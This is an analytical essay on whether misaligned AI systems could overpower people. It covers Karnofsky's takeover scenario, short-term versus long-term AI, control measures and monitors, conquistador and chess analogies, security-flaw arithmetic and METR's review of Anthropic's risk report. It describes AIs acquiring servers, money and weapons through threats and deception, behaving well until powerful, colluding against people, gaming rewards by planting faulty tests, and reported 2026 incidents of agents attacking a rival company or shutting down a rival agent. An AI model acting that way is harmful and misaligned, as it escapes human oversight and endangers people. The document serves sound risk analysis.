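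Karnofsky accepts that if most of the AIs ran in a few places and everyone recognised the danger, people could shut those places down or attack them. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to run. He suggests that they might use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or trick a company into thinking its machines were still doing ordinary work. From there they could earn money, buy hardware and acquire weapons until governments hesitated to attack them.

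Karnofsky leaves motive for later, supposing that "for some weird reason" the systems all try to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they would succeed. So his argument assumes that the AIs share an aim, that they can coordinate without people stopping them in time, and that they can get money, hardware and eventually physical force. Having many copies makes it easier to get these resources, but it doesn't give the copies a common aim.

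### Whose side are the copies on?

Suppose there are 300 million equally capable copies of an AI and 10% of them turn against people. The 30 million rebels face 270 million loyal copies as well as the human population. If all the copies turn, people have no AI help. The share that rebels therefore matters at least as much as the total number.

Copies of one model may well have correlated aims and errors, so a flaw that makes one copy untrustworthy could affect all of them. Using models from several developers reduces this risk, although developers use similar methods and data. Some of Karnofsky's critics expect a balance of power among the AIs of different companies and governments. He replies that this won't help if the AIs are willing to side with one another against people. That is true, but whether they would be willing is the point in dispute.

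The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined a coordinated, unauthorised attack on another AI company that lasted several days. But ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in an Anthropic experiment, designed to provoke bad behaviour, in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Agents can evidently cooperate against people's wishes and can also turn on each other, so it seems unsafe to assume either that they will all act together or that a balance of power among them will be permanent.

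### People with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman argue that by the time anyone builds a dangerous AI, people will have AI engineers, analysts and security experts of their own. They therefore object to comparing a future AI with people as they are today. They call these systems short-term AI, because people can judge each piece of their work as soon as it is finished. The contest would then be between people who use short-term AI and a long-term AI, which pursues its own plans over years.

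On this view, people lose control only if somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and short-term AI can't compete with it in several key fields. Barak and Edelman mainly doubt that short-term AI will fall that far behind. They think engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals. They also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people could follow reasoning they could never have produced.

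Barak and Edelman expect developers to keep training systems on short tasks, which would give those systems little reason to form long-term plans. For example, an AI programmer might earn a reward whenever its code passes a test, and also write the tests for its future work. It could deliberately fail today to plant a faulty test that would make every later task easy. But if its training rewarded each task separately, it would never have learned to give up one reward for later ones, so Barak and Edelman don't expect it to do this.

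This reply works only if the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attacker's, is used wherever an attack might come, and is on the defenders' side. Karnofsky questions the last condition, since the AIs that people turned to for help might be working with the attackers. Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals, although they think this would be easier to avoid than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Agents can also finish much longer tasks than they could when Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, though they are still far from carrying out a plan that requires founding companies and winning elections in several countries.

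Barak and Edelman's doubts about AIs as strategists don't affect Karnofsky's argument, because it assumes AIs that are no better at strategy than people. Their comparison of AIs with people who have AI tools is a good reply to him if people keep control of most of the AIs.

### Keeping capability from becoming power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power and propose to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. For example, a bank could use a highly capable trading program but require it to get permission before moving more than a fixed sum. Most of the methods they suggest are ordinary engineering. A company can give each system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong, and have simpler, more reliable AIs watch the more capable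 ones.

They don't want a person to approve every action. That person would soon approve everything automatically, or a less careful competitor would work faster and win the business.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over power gradually. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Gradual handover doesn't help against a system that deceptively behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look for signs of it by examining a system's inner workings and by using other AIs.

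Narayanan and Kapoor's plan requires care from every organisation whose AI could cause a catastrophe, because caution elsewhere can't make up for one careless army. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis explicitly excludes military AI, one of the most direct ways to turn capability into power.

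The AI Futures Project also doubts that such controls would hold against an AI far more capable than people. A good password keeps out most criminals, but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore worry about their staff's loyalty as well as their computers' security, and the AI Futures Project thinks people will likewise need to be sure of an AI's loyalty.

The two sides partly agree about a modest lead. AI Futures Project accepts that controls can work while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But it expects AI to speed up AI research, so a modest lead would not stay modest for long. Whether controls keep working therefore depends on how quickly a lead can grow.

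### Three small forces that conquered large regions

The argument so far has few real cases behind it, so some writers turn to history. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined.

| Commander | European force | Opponents | What else helped |
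| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | about 500 at first, 1,000 by the end | the Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | the Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | a civil war, an epidemic, alliances with Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | usually about 1,000 | the rulers of strategic ports | local allies, somewhat better ships, armour and cannons, reinforcements from Portugal |

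Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons can explain all this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He guesses that the Europeans combined moderately better technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example of taking an emperor hostage, while the Inca emperor had no reason to expect it. By analogy, an AI might need only somewhat better military software and somewhat more cunning to overpower its opponents.

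But the forces were no longer small when they won. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, the Spaniards made up only about 1% of their own side. The conquest was closer to a rebellion led by foreigners than to 500 men defeating millions. This partly supports Kokotajlo, because a leader who can build such a coalition has more power than the number of his own soldiers suggests. However, Cortés could build it only because many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours already resented them. An AI would likewise need human grievances to exploit, or something valuable to offer.

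Historians also emphasise disease. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives disease and divisions among native peoples more weight than Spanish steel. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and then fled the city, and that it killed both his allies and his enemies. Disease mattered more in Peru, where an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and so led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo accepts that the lesson may be that a moderate advantage is enough in times of chaos, but he doesn't think this changes much. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

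The evidence for Spanish cunning is also less reliable because the conquerors had reason to exaggerate how easily they outwitted the native people. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that their accounts presented the conquest as a just war and depicted the native people as childlike.

Afonso's campaign is the best comparison for rivals with similar tools. Disease didn't help him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he was trying to take ports rather than whole empires, and his ships let him choose where to attack and retreat when an attack failed. He failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the trade route through the Red Sea open.

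Kokotajlo argues that these were not a few lucky successes among many failures, but some similar expeditions did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have returned to Spanish territory. The Maya had no single emperor to take hostage, and their last kingdom held out until 1697.

Opponents also learn. Inca rebels later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although they couldn't retake their capital. Japan had more time after American warships arrived in 1853, and it bought and copied Western weapons and industry and kept its independence. A modest lead is most dangerous when opponents don't recognise the attack or have no time to adapt. AI companies already study one another's products closely and usually catch up within months. That may be fast enough to counter a slow attempt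 to gain power, but not one that takes a week.

### How much material can skill replace?

Chess offers a more precise way to compare skill with resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In January 2016 the chess program Komodo played four handicap games against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, whose rating was more than 500 points lower. Komodo drew the three games that it started with less material, twice a pawn down and once with a knight in place of a rook. It won the fourth, which Nakamura began with several free moves. Komodo's very large advantage in skill made up for a small shortage of material, but it was not enough for an easy win.

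The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, once estimated how large a rating difference makes up for a missing knight.

| Stronger player, without a knight | Weaker player with an even chance | Rating difference | Stronger player's expected odds in a normal game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points | 32 to 1 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points | 10 to 1 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points | 5.6 to 1 |
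| 1100 | 900 | 200 points | 3.2 to 1 |

These are rough estimates from experience, but they imply that a player who wins 55% of normal games, a lead of only 35 rating points, isn't strong enough to make up for a missing knight at any of these levels. The missing knight also matters more as the players get better, because strong players rarely waste an extra piece. If the same is true outside chess, giving everyone good AI advisers would make superior resources harder to overcome.

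Engines have since become better at playing with a handicap. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it does little to set traps when it is losing. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, trained special versions to play people without a knight, a rook or the queen. These versions keep the game complicated and steer towards positions where people tend to make mistakes. The version without a knight has beaten grandmasters, who usually have ratings of about 2500 or more, in fast games, though people do better with more time to think.

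If the grandmaster could use a free chess engine, he would almost certainly win with the extra knight, even if his engine was somewhat weaker than Leela. This is a small example of Barak and Edelman's comparison. Once both sides have similar tools, the side with more material usually wins, so the attacker's best chance is to strike before the other side has the tools or starts using them. But chess doesn't allow recruiting from the other side, which is how Cortés, who started with very few soldiers, got most of his army.

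### Who finds the flaws first?

Attackers and defenders already use similar AI tools in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender finds and fixes some of them, and the attacker then searches for the rest.

| Share of flaws the defender fixes | Share of the rest the attacker finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
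| 90% | 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.09 | 9% |

If a program has 100 flaws, a defender who goes from finding 90% of them to finding 99% cuts the number left for an attacker from ten to one. If the defender stays at 90% and the attacker makes the same improvement, the attacker gains less than one usable flaw on average. Small gains also compound for the defender, since two independent checks that each catch 90% of flaws together miss only one in 100.

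The last column shows why defenders still worry. An attacker may need only one flaw and can often choose among many targets. If 1,000 organisations each have a 9% chance of being vulnerable, about 90 of them will be. That is enough for a criminal looking for money, but an attacker who wanted a decisive advantage would also have to overcome the well-defended ones.

The table also assumes that the two sides' searches are independent. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which helps whoever searches first. A defender who gets a new model a month before attackers do can fix most of the flaws they would have found, but a delay in using it leaves the easiest flaws for attackers to find.

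An Anthropic test gives some idea of how much a better model helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave nine models older versions of four software projects and counted how many of 21 known logic bugs each rediscovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. If a defender had only Opus 4.5 and an attacker had Mythos 5.2, the attacker would find at least ten bugs the defender had missed.

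Some of the improvement may come from memory, since newer models recognised many of the older bugs when researchers asked about them. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the scores were zero, one and five, so most of the trend remains. Many logic bugs are useless to an attacker, so the counts don't directly measure successful attacks.

One result favours defenders. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, but 20 when researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. The people who write a program usually know such rules better than outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of advantage, arguing that AI would often help defenders more because they can examine their own systems and fix problems before anyone attacks.

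Evidence from the security industry suggests that speed matters to both sides. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* summarises claims by Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to several leading models. The company said that three weeks of analysis with these models matched a year of manual security testing, and that an attacker with AI might need as little as 25 minutes to get from first access to stealing data. It also estimated that the models were about 50% more efficient at coding than their predecessors, and said this was enough to turn an assistant into an autonomous operator. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. But its claim about autonomous operation is plausible, because small gains at each step matter a lot in long tasks.

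Mathematical proof would give defenders a more lasting advantage than searching for flaws, because a proof can cover every input up to a given size, while a test tries only particular inputs. Barak and Edelman hoped in 2022 that AI would make such proofs far more common. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written them for 123 open-source software libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software passes data to a library. An independent program checked the proofs, and Claude repaired bugs that conventional testing had missed for years. According to Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

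The proofs cover only stated properties under stated assumptions. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A proof about software also can't stop an attacker from bribing an employee or stealing a password. Still, if defenders can prove more and more software safe at low cost, a slightly cleverer attacker will gain nothing from studying that software, just as a cleverer player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses.

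### Why METR judged the risk low

According to ITmedia, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the company's assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

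Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's case depends more on its models' aims than on its ability to contain them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report rates the company as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had been missed.

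METR's verdict is evidence that the leading models of July 2026 were not yet capable enough to overpower their opponents, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a somewhat more capable model. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so people can rely on the models' limited capability for less time. The risk could therefore rise even if the models' aims stay the same, unless safeguards improve quickly enough to compensate.
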